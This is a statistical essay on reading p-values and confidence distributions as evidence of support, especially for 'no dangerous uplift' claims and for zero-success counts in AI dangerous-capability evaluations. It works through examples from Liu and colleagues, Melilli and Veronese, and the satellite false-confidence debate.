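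The argument is good for one-sided hypotheses, because the direct supports of a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 1 (though with counts of successes, the two p-values don't add up to exactly 1). "Uplift is at most 1" has a support of 0.96, so the reversed null, "uplift is at least 1", has a p-value of 0.04. A p-value of at least 0.95 for "uplift is at most the margin" is therefore equivalent to rejecting the reversed null at the 0.05 level. A p-value of 0.8 is more support than 0.5, as Liu and colleagues say, but the reversed null would still have a p-value of 0.2, so by the usual standard evaluators could not rule out the danger.

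The two-sided p-value for "exactly 0" has no useful opposite of this kind, because the direct support for "not exactly 0" is always 1 and that hypothesis includes both harmless and dangerous uplifts.

Liu and colleagues also appeal to Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before the data come in, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. If the prior is flat, treating every possible uplift as equally plausible, the posterior in the example is a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.4, which is identical to the CD. The posterior probability that uplift is at most 0 is then 0.23, the same as the one-sided p-value. In their view, this match makes reading a p-value as support "a clarification rather than a misinterpretation".

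The match depends on the flat prior, which evaluators may have no reason to hold. Given the same data, with a p-value of 0.23, someone who expected an uplift near 0 before the trial, with a standard deviation of 0.4, would end with a 30% probability that the uplift is at most 0. Someone who expected an uplift near 1, with the same standard deviation, would end with a 1% probability.

The agreement also weakens when there is more than one parameter. Reid describes an example by the statistician Charles Stein in which researchers estimate many normal means and want the sum of their squares. Suppose evaluators measured uplift on 25 separate tasks, each with a standard error of 0.4, and the model gave no help on any of them. The true sum of squares would be 0, but the mean of the flat-prior posterior would be 8 on average. Evaluators therefore can't freely combine support values from separate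 tasks as though they were ordinary probabilities.

An application in Liu and colleagues' paper shows how a middling p-value can easily be mistaken for a reassuring one. They tested whether a computer simulation of a queue matched the real system. Their null hypothesis was that the average difference was at most 0.154 in queue length and at most 0.28 in waiting time. They obtained a p-value of 0.486 from 15 paired observations and concluded that the differences were acceptable. But the average difference in queue length in the observations they print is 0.177, which is above the 0.154 limit. An evaluator who followed the same practice could declare a model safe even though the best estimate of its uplift was above the acceptable margin.

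### Which guarantees are exact

For one-sided hypotheses and single points, the limit on false positives holds exactly at any sample size, provided that H is an exact CD. Evaluators who reject "uplift is at most 0" when its full support is 0.05 or less will wrongly reject it in at most 5% of trials. For bounded intervals and combinations of intervals, Liu and colleagues prove the limit only as the sample grows, and they assume that the CD narrows around the true value. In the simple normal case with an exact standard error, their interval formula matches the p-value of an older exact test, so the exact limit also applies to the figure of 0.71.

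Their simulations with 30 and 200 measurements suggest that full support also behaves well for narrow intervals in small samples. But they ran each setting only 50 times, which is too few to reliably distinguish a 5% false-positive rate from a 10% one.

Real evaluations often lack an exact CD. If evaluators use a normal approximation with an estimated standard error, or if their data are counts of successes, H meets the second condition only approximately. All the guarantees then hold only for large samples.

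Even the exact guarantees limit only false positives, as any significance level does, so in a small trial "no dangerous uplift" can still get high support when it is false.

### CD-support and CD*-support

Melilli and Veronese (2024), in *Confidence distributions and hypothesis testing*, use the same distribution but do not try to reproduce the p-value in every case. Their CD-support is direct support under another name, and they recommend it for one-sided hypotheses and wide intervals. For a point or a narrow interval from θ1 to θ2, they propose

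CD*-support = min{H(θ2), 1 − H(θ1)}.

To calculate CD*-support, evaluators find how much of the CD lies on each side of the interval and subtract the larger share from 1. For "exactly 0", the larger share is the 0.77 above 0, so the CD*-support is 0.23. This is half the two-sided p-value, because Melilli and Veronese count only the tail on the far side of the estimate and see no consistent justification for doubling it. The CD*-support of a point can therefore never exceed 0.5. To keep false positives at 5% for a point hypothesis, evaluators would have to reject it only when its CD*-support falls below 0.025.

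The table gives all the measures for the uplift example. The figures are rounded, so direct and indirect support do not always add up exactly to full support.

| Hypothesis about the uplift | Direct, strong or CD-support | Indirect support | Full support | Weak support | CD*-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
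| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.69 |
| At least 0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Melilli and Veronese justify their measures mainly by coherence, meaning that a broader hypothesis never gets less support than a narrower one inside it. Full support lacks this property, as the statistician Mark Schervish showed for p-values in 1996. For example, "exactly 0" gets 0.45, while "at most 0", which includes it, gets 0.23. Weak support is coherent but crude, because it equals 1 for any interval that contains the median of the CD.

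The measures also respond differently to poor data. Suppose the trial had been much smaller, with the same estimate of 0.3 but a standard error of 1.6. Full support for "between −0.5 and 0.5" would rise from 0.71 to 0.86, although the data would constrain the uplift much less. CD-support would fall from 0.67 to 0.24 and CD*-support from 0.69 to 0.55. Similarly, in one of Melilli and Veronese's normal examples, as the standard error grows from 0.14 to 0.32, the p-value for an interval around the estimate rises from 0.78 to 0.88, while its CD-support drops from 0.50 to 0.25. CD-support is therefore the safer number to report for a bounded interval.

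Melilli and Veronese also simulated 100,000 sample means for each of several settings. In one, the hypothesis was that the true mean lay between 2.0 and 2.5, but the real value was 2.7, with a standard error of 0.32. A test at the 0.05 level failed to reject this false hypothesis 85% of the time, while CD*-support reached 0.6 or more, which they treat as high, only 16% of the time. This comparison makes their measure look better than it should, because failing to reject a hypothesis is not the same as claiming it is true. When the real value was 2.3, with the same standard error, the hypothesis was true, but its support fell below 0.4, which they treat as low, 30% of the time. Still, the 16% is a useful warning to evaluators that noisy data can give apparently good support to a range that does not contain the true value.

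To decide between two hypotheses, Melilli and Veronese assign a loss of a1 to wrongly accepting a hypothesis and a0 to wrongly rejecting it, and accept it only when its CD-support exceeds a1/(a0 + a1). If the losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If evaluators think missing a dangerous ability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, they need support above 0.95 for "uplift is at most the margin", which amounts to rejecting the reversed null at the 0.05 level. In the example, the support for "uplift is at most 0.5" is 0.69, which would be enough only if a missed danger were less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

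## What a large support value shows and what it does not

In the invented uplift trial, the estimate was 0.3 points, and full support for "uplift is between −0.5 and 0.5" rose when the standard error went from 0.4 to 1.6. Suppose a much cruder trial gives the same estimate with a standard error of 4. Full support rises further, to 0.94, even though the evaluators have learned almost nothing about the model. The cruder trial's 95% confidence interval runs from −7.5 to 8.1 points, which is most of the range a ten-point scale allows.

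### Noise can raise support

In the table, the estimate stays at 0.3 and only the standard error changes. The middle three columns are for the claim that uplift is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Standard error | Direct support | Indirect support | Full support | Support for "at most 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
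| 4 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

Direct support falls as the standard error grows because less of the wider confidence distribution lies inside the fixed interval. Indirect support here is twice the share of the distribution below −0.5, the interval's less favourable end. That share rises from 2% with a standard error of 0.4 to 42% with a standard error of 4, where indirect support is 0.84. As the standard error grows further, the share approaches one half and indirect support approaches 1.

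The most precise trial in the table and the noisiest one have the same full support, even though the precise trial rules out any uplift above about 0.55 points and the noisy one rules out almost nothing. With an estimate of 0.3, full support is at least about 0.71 whatever the standard error.

Noisy trials seldom give an estimate so close to zero, and noise lowers full support on average when the model is harmless but raises it when the model is dangerous. If the true uplift is 2 points, the average full support for "between −0.5 and 0.5" rises from below 0.01 with a standard error of 0.4 to about 0.46 with a standard error of 4.

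One-sided support is less misleading. A very wide distribution splits almost evenly around any threshold, so noise moves one-sided support towards 0.5. Noisier data double the support for "at most 0" (no uplift) from 0.23 to 0.47, but they can't raise it above 0.5 unless the estimate itself is below 0. For "at most 0.5", the estimate is already below the threshold, so noise lowers the support from 0.69 to 0.52.

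Melilli and Veronese give a starker case, in which the hypothesis is that the true mean lies between 2.75 and 2.85, but the estimate is 2.7, outside that interval. As the standard error grows from 0.14 to 0.32, the p-value still rises from 0.51 to 0.76, while CD-support (their name for direct support) falls from 0.22 to 0.12. CD*-support, their alternative for narrow intervals, also rises, from 0.36 to 0.44, because it is the smaller of two one-sided supports and so also moves towards 0.5 as noise increases.

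Liu and colleagues' "same setting" rule is a partial answer, because it excludes comparisons between results with standard errors of 0.4 and 4. But evaluators often need such comparisons, because they want to compare a new trial with last year's or another company's, and the trials differ in size.

The rise also follows from limiting false positives. If a hypothesis is true, a valid p-value has to exceed 0.5 in at least half of all trials, however poor the data are. Otherwise a test at the 0.5 level would reject the hypothesis too often. No single number can meet this requirement and also drop towards zero when the data are worthless, as a measure of evidence for a narrow claim ought to.

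### A wider hypothesis can get less support

Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, showed with a numerical example that p-values for intervals are not coherent, meaning that a wider interval can get less support than a narrower one inside it. With an estimate of 2.18 and a standard error of 1, the p-value is 0.0502 for the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0.0498 for the interval from −0.82 to 0.52. At the 0.05 level, a researcher would reject the wider interval and keep the narrower one.

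The gap in that example is tiny, but it has a general cause. A two-sided p-value for a point doubles the tail probability that a one-sided p-value counts once. As an interval gets longer, its p-value falls from the doubled value towards the single one. With Schervish's data, the p-value is 0.093 for "exactly 0.5", 0.050 for "between −0.5 and 0.5" and 0.046 for "at most 0.5", so support falls even though each hypothesis contains the one before it.

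Full support for an interval uses the same formula, which Liu and colleagues describe as a version of Schervish's for samples of any size. It therefore has the same flaw, which is easier to see in large values than in small ones. In the original uplift trial, with a standard error of 0.4, full support is 0.69 for "at most 0.5", 0.71 for "between −0.5 and 0.5", and 0.85 for "between −0.1 and 0.5". It is exactly 1 for "between 0.1 and 0.5", because the estimate is the midpoint of that interval. A model that makes people slightly worse at the task is not dangerous, so evaluators have no natural lower limit for a tolerable uplift. By choosing one, they could set the support anywhere from 0.69 to 1 without changing the margin or the data.

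Direct support can't fall when a hypothesis is widened, because widening only adds to the hypothesis's share of the distribution. CD*-support can't fall either, because neither of the two one-sided supports it compares falls when the interval widens. In Schervish's example, widening the interval raises direct support from 0.043 to 0.047 and CD*-support from 0.046 to 0.048.

Schervish mentions a court case, *E.E.O.C. v. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond*, in which the plaintiff's statistician had to explain to a judge why the right p-value was the one-sided 0.037 and not the two-sided 0.074. The difference mattered because the conventional 0.05 threshold lay between them.

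Schervish considered defending p-values by using them only to compare different data sets against a single fixed hypothesis, which resembles the "same setting" rule. But each hypothesis then has its own scale of support. With an estimate of 2.7 and a standard error of 1, "exactly 0.9" has a p-value of 0.072 and "at most 1" has one of 0.045. Since "at most 1" includes 0.9, the 0.072 must stand for less support than the 0.045. Schervish also considered reading a p-value as support minus a penalty for including values far from the data. That explains the interval example but fails for some other kinds of data. Even where it works, a low p-value might mean only that the hypothesis includes some values that fit the data poorly along with others that fit well.

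The conflict also appears when researchers study two quantities together. Patriota, in *A classical measure of evidence for general null hypotheses*, takes 100 paired measurements with averages of 0.14 and −0.16 and a known standard deviation of 1. The p-value is 0.10 for "both true means are zero" and 0.03 for "the two means are equal". At the 5% level, researchers would reject the claim that the means are equal but not the claim that both are zero, even though the second claim implies the first. Evaluators who measure uplift on two tasks could run into the same problem.

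Patriota draws confidence regions for both means at once and finds the highest significance level at which the region still contains values that satisfy the hypothesis. For these data, that level is about 0.104 for "both zero" and 0.105 for "equal", which is coherent. Patriota doesn't regard the conflict as a contradiction in classical statistics, because p-values were never meant to rank hypotheses by their evidence.

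### Values of 0.8 and 0.5 can be equally likely

If the true uplift is exactly 0, the p-value for "exactly 0" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It has a 10% chance of falling between 0.75 and 0.85, and the same chance of falling between 0.45 and 0.55. The same holds for the p-value for "uplift is at most 0.5" when the true uplift is exactly 0.5. A larger trial doesn't change this. If evaluators repeatedly tested a model that provides no uplift, the difference between a p-value of 0.8 in one trial and 0.5 in another would be pure chance.

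A p-value of 0.8 can still be stronger evidence of no effect than 0.5, if a real effect would make 0.8 less likely than 0.5. Suppose a trial has 80% power to detect the effect its planners had in mind. A two-sided p-value of 0.8 then favours "no effect" over that effect by about 40 to 1, and a p-value of 0.5 favours it by about 15 to 1. In a smaller trial with 17% power for the same effect, the ratios are only 1.6 and 1.3. A p-value of 0.5 from the large trial is therefore much stronger evidence of absence than 0.8 from the small one.

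If a hypothesis is one-sided, the true uplift may lie well inside the tolerable range, and high support values are then common when the data are precise. The next table shows the chance that the hypothesis "uplift is at most 0.5" gets a support value of 0.8 or more.

| True uplift | Standard error 0.4 | Standard error 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 17% |

A support of 0.8 or more is some evidence that a model is harmless if the standard error is 0.4, because a harmless model gives such a result far more often than one that adds a full point. If the standard error is 4, the two models give it almost equally often. Simulations by Liu and colleagues fit this pattern. When the true mean was 0 and the hypothesis was that it lay between −0.5 and 0.5, the p-values clustered near 1 as the sample grew to 200.

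### How often high support is wrong

Melilli and Veronese's simulation also covered a narrow interval, from 2.75 to 2.85. CD*-support for such a narrow interval cannot go much above 0.5, so here they treat values below 0.2 as low and values of 0.3 or more as high.

| True mean | Standard error | Low support | Middle | High support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (hypothesis true) | 0.14 | 23% | 15% | 62% |
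| 2.8 (hypothesis true) | 0.32 | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| 3.0 (hypothesis false) | 0.14 | 59% | 12% | 28% |
| 3.0 (hypothesis false) | 0.32 | 41% | 17% | 42% |
| 3.2 (hypothesis false) | 0.14 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| 3.2 (hypothesis false) | 0.32 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

With the larger standard error, the interval got high support 50% of the time when it contained the true mean and 42% of the time when the true mean was 3.0, so high support was almost useless for distinguishing the two cases. Melilli and Veronese count only the 42% as errors, but the error rate is 59% if the middle results also count as failures to spot a false hypothesis.

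They compare the 42% with a test at the 0.05 level, which failed to reject the false hypothesis 91% of the time. Much of their measure's advantage comes from the choice of cut-off. For a point hypothesis, a CD*-support of 0.3 is the same as a two-sided p-value of 0.6. When the hypothesis was "exactly 2.35" and the true mean was 2.55, their measure was wrong 33% of the time in the noisiest setting and the p-value 90% of the time, but the first rate uses a p-value cut-off of 0.6 and the second a cut-off of 0.05. When "exactly 2.35" was true, it got low support in 40% of samples at every noise level, as expected if support is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

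A one-sided hypothesis and a higher cutoff for support gave better results. Melilli and Veronese simulated 1,000 drug trials with a maximum of 50 patients each. Researchers stopped a trial once the CD-support for "the response rate is at most 20%", or for its opposite, passed 0.9. They wrongly concluded "at most 20%" in 4.6% of trials when the true rate was 40%, and "above 20%" in 13% when it was 10%. Mistakes would be more common at a true rate of 25%, which is much closer to the 20% threshold than 40% is.

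### False confidence

Satellite operators faced a more serious version of the noise problem. Before two satellites pass each other, operators use tracking data to compute a probability distribution over the distance between the satellites. The collision probability is the share of that distribution in which the satellites collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, showed that beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lower this probability.

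In the simplest version, the satellites collide if their separation falls inside a circle whose radius R is their combined size. If S is the standard error in each direction, the computed collision probability is at most 1 − e^(−R²/2S²), which it reaches when the best estimate is a direct hit. When S is ten times R, that maximum is 0.5%, so the operators will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. Ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

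A lower alarm threshold helps only if S is not too large relative to R. A NASA team treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when S is ten times R, 65% when S is twenty times R, and none when S is more than about 34 times R.

Their false confidence theorem generalises the problem. For any true parameter value and any two numbers α and p between 0 and 1, there is a false hypothesis that gets a confidence of at least 1 − α with a probability of at least p. The theorem covers ordinary confidence distributions and Bayesian posteriors, which have a smooth density with a limited height. The proof uses an interval around the true value, narrow enough to hold at most α of the distribution with a probability of at least p. The hypothesis that the value lies outside this interval is false, but it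 gets the remaining confidence, which is then at least 1 − α.

In the uplift trial with a standard error of 0.4, an interval 0.05 points wide never contains more than 5% of the distribution. The claim "uplift is not between 0.975 and 1.025" therefore always gets at least 95% support, even if the true uplift is 1 and the claim is false. Nobody would base a safety decision on that claim, so the theorem matters only if it also affects claims people care about, as it did with the satellites.

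The theorem also undermines the apparent advantage of direct support in the noise example. When support for "between −0.5 and 0.5" fell to 0.10, support for "outside −0.5 to 0.5" rose to 0.90, although the worthless trial gave no evidence for that either. Shares of a distribution must add up to 1, so support can't be low for both claims, even when we don't know which is true.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that the fault lies in the operators' method, which converts a distribution over two coordinates into one for distance. They construct a confidence distribution for the distance directly, from how the estimated distance varies over repeated measurements. They simulated satellites that would just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a collision radius of 2. Confidence in safety grew with the noise under the operators' method,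 while the direct method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only 5% of 100,000 data sets.

They also worked through a noisy measurement with an observed distance of 5 and a standard error of 2.5. The usual 90% interval ran from 2.01 to 9.57 and missed the true distance, while theirs ran from 0 to 8.63. They added that experienced analysts already know about the problem and use the collision probability to flag dangerous encounters, but don't treat a low value as proof of safety.

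Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, objected that the new distribution is reliable only for one-sided claims. They set the true distance to 2 and tested the false claim "the distance is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5". The distribution tended to give this claim a confidence close to 1. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) defends Cunen and colleagues on technical grounds. Their distribution puts positive probability on a distance of exactly zero, so it lacks the smooth density that the theorem assumes, and false confidence in "no collision" stays limited. This limit applies to the claim operators care about, but not to every other claim about the distance.

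The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Martin and colleagues accept that satellite operators need only a one-sided claim, and a distribution built directly for the right quantity works for such a claim. This supports the confidence-distribution account in its simplest use, because "uplift is at most the margin" is also one-sided.

A large support value can also be misleading when evaluators combine results. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model counts as dangerous only if its uplift reaches the margin in all of them. For each stage, evaluators take the share of the confidence distribution above the margin, and they multiply the five shares to get the support for "dangerous". If all five estimates land exactly on the margin, each share is one half and the product is 3%, so "not dangerous" gets 97% support. A model whose true uplift is exactly at the margin in every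 stage is dangerous, but if the five estimates are independent, "not dangerous" gets at least 95% support in about 82% of evaluations. To keep that error rate below 5%, evaluators could instead require a p-value of 0.01 or less for the reversed null in at least one stage before concluding "not dangerous".

Statisticians can't yet say in general which hypotheses are at risk. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) finds the effect in models with a single parameter, but the extreme cases involve non-linear functions of several parameters, such as a ratio or a distance. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) still describes the cause as an open question, with non-linearity as the current conjecture. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, gives an example with a harmless-looking ratio. Samples of ten were drawn from a distribution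 with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the true standard deviation was ten times the mean. A standard Bayesian analysis tended to give a probability close to 1 to the false claim that it was at most nine times the mean.

### Compatibility and plausibility

Two other readings keep the p-value but do not treat a large one as positive support. In the first, used by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland and others, the p-value measures compatibility, or how well the data fit a hypothesis together with the test's other assumptions. Data can be compatible with many hypotheses at once. In the trial with a standard error of 4, the two-sided p-value is 0.94 for an uplift of exactly 0 points, 0.67 for exactly 2 and 0.50 for exactly 3. The trial is compatible with both no uplift and an uplift of 3 points, though it would be odd to say that it supports both.

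Greenland also converts p-values into bits of information against the hypothesis, where one bit is as surprising as a coin toss landing heads. A p-value of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, 0.5 is one bit and 0.8 is 0.3 bits, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 is less than one bit.

Martin and Liu (2014), in *A Note on P-Values Interpreted as Plausibilities*, assess a hypothesis using two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief measures the positive evidence for the hypothesis. Plausibility measures the lack of evidence against it, and equals 1 minus the belief in its opposite. Plausibility is never lower than belief, and the gap between them is the uncertainty that the data don't resolve. Martin and Liu prove that, under mild conditions, a p-value is the plausibility of the null hypothesis. A small p-value therefore makes the null hypothesis implausible, as in the Higgs boson announcement, but a large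 one only sets an upper limit on belief in it. When plausibility is high and belief is low, they write, "there is no clear decision to be made", and researchers may need more data.

This also explains Schervish's example. P-values for different hypotheses can measure plausibility on different scales, so it makes no sense to rank them. This explanation removes the paradox, but it means we can no longer claim that full support is one general scale of evidence.

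Martin and colleagues use the same idea to repair confidence distributions. They give each possible value θ the plausibility 1 − |2H(θ) − 1|, which is the indirect support of a single point. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) makes the same link through the confidence curve, |2H(θ) − 1|. The plausibility of a hypothesis is the highest plausibility of any θ inside it, and the belief in it is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any θ outside it. When Martin and colleagues reran their satellite simulation this way, the false claim no longer tended to get high belief. Martin calls a method valid if, for every false hypothesis, the belief exceeds 1 − α in at most a fraction α of trials.

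For the uplift example, with the estimate at 0.3, the figures are as follows.

| Hypothesis about the uplift | Belief and plausibility, standard error 0.4 | Belief and plausibility, standard error 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 and 1 | 0.04 and 1 |
| Below −0.5 or above 0.5 | 0 and 0.62 | 0 and 0.96 |
| Exactly 0 | 0 and 0.45 | 0 and 0.94 |

After the noisy trial, nearly every hypothesis remains plausible, but the data justify almost no belief in any of them. On the same data, the full support value for the first hypothesis was 0.94, and the direct support value for its opposite was 0.90.

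On this reading, evaluators can have a belief of 0.95 in "uplift is at most the margin" only if every uplift above the margin has a plausibility of 0.05 or less. That happens when the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the margin, which is a slightly stricter requirement than rejecting the reversed null. The lowest margin that passes is about 1.1 points when the standard error is 0.4 and 8.1 points when it is 4.

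## Computing support from a small test suite with no or few successes

The examples so far used an uplift score that can fall anywhere on a scale. A task suite instead produces a count of successes, which is often zero for hard tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a typical case from April 2026. AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts each, so both scored 0 of 10.

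Suppose evaluators decide that a success rate of 10% per attempt would be dangerous. On the confidence-distribution account, 0 successes in 10 attempts gives the hypothesis that the success rate p is at most 10% a support of 0.65, 0.86 or 1, depending on which of three confidence distributions (CDs) the evaluators use. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and share one success rate, which may not be true of repeated runs.

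### Why counts have no exact confidence distribution

For a CD to be exact, the values of H at the true rate must spread evenly between 0 and 1 over repeated tests. A model given ten attempts has only 11 possible scores, so H can take only 11 values at the true rate. If the true rate is 10%, the model scores 0 in 35% of evaluations, 1 in 39% and 2 in 19%. H therefore takes one of three values 93% of the time, and no formula for H can make that spread even. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) describes the same problem for p-values and confidence intervals. With discrete data, the p-value is not unique, and the share of intervals that contain the true rate cannot match the stated confidence level at every true rate.

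Evaluators computing a p-value from a count have to decide whether to include the probability of the observed count itself, which can be large. It is the difference between the probability of a count "at least as high" as the observed one and the probability of a "higher" one. For a normally distributed estimate, these two probabilities are equal because an exact tie has probability zero.

### Three distributions for k successes in n attempts

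*A note on Dempster-Shafer Recombination of Confidence Distributions* (Hannig and Xie, 2012) uses a construction that shows where the different distributions come from. Each attempt gets a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeds if that number is at most p. If k of the n attempts succeed, exactly k of the numbers are at or below p, so p must lie between the k-th smallest number and the next one up.

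Evaluators never see the draws, but they know how the draws are distributed once sorted. The k-th smallest of the n draws follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, which is the left CD, and the next smallest follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which is the right CD. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1. A larger first number shifts the distribution towards 1, and a larger second number shifts it towards 0.

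The k-th smallest draw is at or below p0 exactly when at least k draws are, which is also when a model with a success rate of p0 would succeed at least k times. Writing T for the number of successes of such a model, the support for "p is at most p0" is therefore

left CD: H(p0) = Pr(T ≥ k)

right CD: H(p0) = Pr(T > k).

The left CD counts the observed result in the tail, and the right CD leaves it out. Melilli and Veronese prefer a compromise called the middle CD, whose density is proportional to the square root of the product of the other two densities. The left density is proportional to p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k) and the right to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k−1), so the middle density is proportional to p^(k−1/2) × (1 − p)^(n−k−1/2), which is a Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2) distribution. Melilli and Veronese prove that, at the true rate, the middle CD's values are on average closer to a uniform distribution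 than those of the other two.

Since Pr(T ≥ k) is larger than Pr(T > k), the left CD always gives "p is at most p0" more support than the right CD does. One sentence in Melilli and Veronese's paper states the reverse, but this is probably a slip, since it conflicts with their own inequality and with their result that the ordinary p-value for this hypothesis comes from the left CD. Cui and Xie call the two CDs "upper" and "lower" but switch the names between the definition and the example, so the formulas are a safer guide.

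For ten attempts, the support for "p is at most 10%" is as follows.

| Successes | How often a model with a true rate of 10% scores this | Right CD | Middle CD | Left CD (ordinary p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Only the left CD limits false positives for the hypothesis "p is at most 10%" as Liu and colleagues require of a p-value. If evaluators reject this hypothesis whenever its support is 0.05 or less, they need four successes with the left CD, which a model with a true rate of 10% achieves about 1% of the time. With the right or middle CD, three successes are enough, and they would wrongly reject the hypothesis for that model 7% of the time.

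The choice of CD matters less when successes and failures are both common. In Melilli and Veronese's example of an election poll, 9 of 20 voters favour a candidate, and the hypothesis is that at least half of all voters do. Support for the hypothesis is 0.25 under the left CD, 0.41 under the right CD and 0.33 under the middle CD. With 27 of 60 voters, the figures are about 0.18, 0.26 and 0.22. Dangerous-capability tests usually produce few or no successes, and there the three distributions differ most.

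### No successes

If the model never succeeds, the ordinary p-value for "p is at most p0" is always 1, so the left CD is concentrated entirely at a success rate of exactly zero. By this measure, one failed attempt supports safety as fully as a thousand, and it supports "p is at most one in a million" as fully as "p is at most 10%".

Constructing the p-value differently would not help, because any exact p-value for the hypothesis "p is at most p0" must equal 1 when the model never succeeds. The hypothesis includes p = 0, and a model with a success rate of zero fails every time. If evaluators assigned a p-value of 0.9 to a run of failures, that model would get 0.9 in every test, but Liu and colleagues' definition allows a value of 0.9 or less in at most 90% of tests. The same reasoning rules out every other value below 1.

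The right and middle CDs avoid this because they limit false positives only in large samples. With no successes, the right CD is Beta(1, n), and its support for "p is at most p0" is

1 − (1 − p0)^n.

The next table shows what happens as the number of failed attempts grows.

| Attempts, all failed | Right CD, p0 = 10% | Middle CD, p0 = 10% | Right CD, p0 = 1% | Middle CD, p0 = 1% | Left CD, any p0 |
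|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 300 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1 |

With the right CD, support starts near zero, rises with every failure, and is lower for the more demanding claim. A measure of evidence for absence should behave this way. One-sided support did worse in the uplift example, where very noisy data pushed it towards 0.5 instead of zero.

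The right-CD support depends mainly on n × p0, the number of successes expected from a model exactly at the threshold. A hundred failures with p0 at 1%, a thousand with p0 at 0.1% and ten thousand with p0 at 0.01% all give a right-CD support of 0.63. The left CD gives 1 in all three cases, so a large n alone does not make the two distributions agree. Large-sample guarantees therefore offer little reassurance when the threshold is so low that even a dangerous model would rarely succeed during the test.

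Liu and colleagues' argument from flat-prior Bayesian posteriors also supports using the right CD here. After n failures, a flat prior on the success rate p gives a posterior probability of 1 − (1 − p0)^(n+1) that p is at most p0. For ten failures and p0 at 10%, that is 0.69, which is close to the right CD's 0.65 and far from the p-value of 1. With p0 at 1%, it is 0.10, the same as the right CD after rounding.

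The middle CD gives more support to a low p than it appears to, because it equals the Bayesian posterior from the Jeffreys prior, a common default. That prior gives "p is at most 10%" a probability of 0.20 before the model has attempted anything. The lower the threshold, the more this initial support matters. For ten failures and p0 at 0.1%, the right CD gives 0.01 and the middle CD gives 0.11.

In Melilli and Veronese's simulated drug trials, which stopped once the support for either hypothesis passed 0.9, six failures in a row are enough to conclude with the middle CD that "the response rate is at most 20%". The right CD would require eleven. A drug with a true rate of 40% fails six times in a row in 4.7% of trials, which accounts for nearly all of the wrong conclusions they found at that rate (4.6%). If the true rate were 21%, six straight failures would happen about a quarter of the time.

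Some statisticians average the left and right CDs directly, which they call the half correction. With zero successes, this average puts half of the confidence on a success rate of exactly zero, so support for "p is at most p0" is always at least 0.5. For ten failures and p0 at 1%, the support is 0.55, compared with 0.35 from the middle CD. Thornton and Xie (2020), in *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions*, note that this average is only an approximate CD, and they do not use it for finite samples.

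### The reversed null and the upper bound

For k successes, the p-value of the reversed null ("p is at least p0") is Pr(T ≤ k). Every count is either at most k or above k, so

right-CD support for "p is at most p0" = Pr(T > k) = 1 − Pr(T ≤ k) = 1 − (p-value of the reversed null).

This holds for any number of successes. With 0 successes in 10 attempts and a threshold of 10%, the reversed null has a p-value of 0.9^10 = 0.35, meaning that a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of evaluations. No evaluator would reject the reversed null with a p-value of 0.35, so a support of 0.65 is only weak evidence that the model's success rate is below 10%.

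The identity also explains why, for counts, the p-values of two opposite hypotheses add up to more than 1. Both p-values include the probability of the observed result, so their sum is 1 + Pr(T = k). Here the sum is 1.35, and all of the extra 0.35 counts toward the claim that the model is safe.

A related number is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest success rate that the data do not reject. With no successes and a 95% confidence level, evaluators find it by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

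upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

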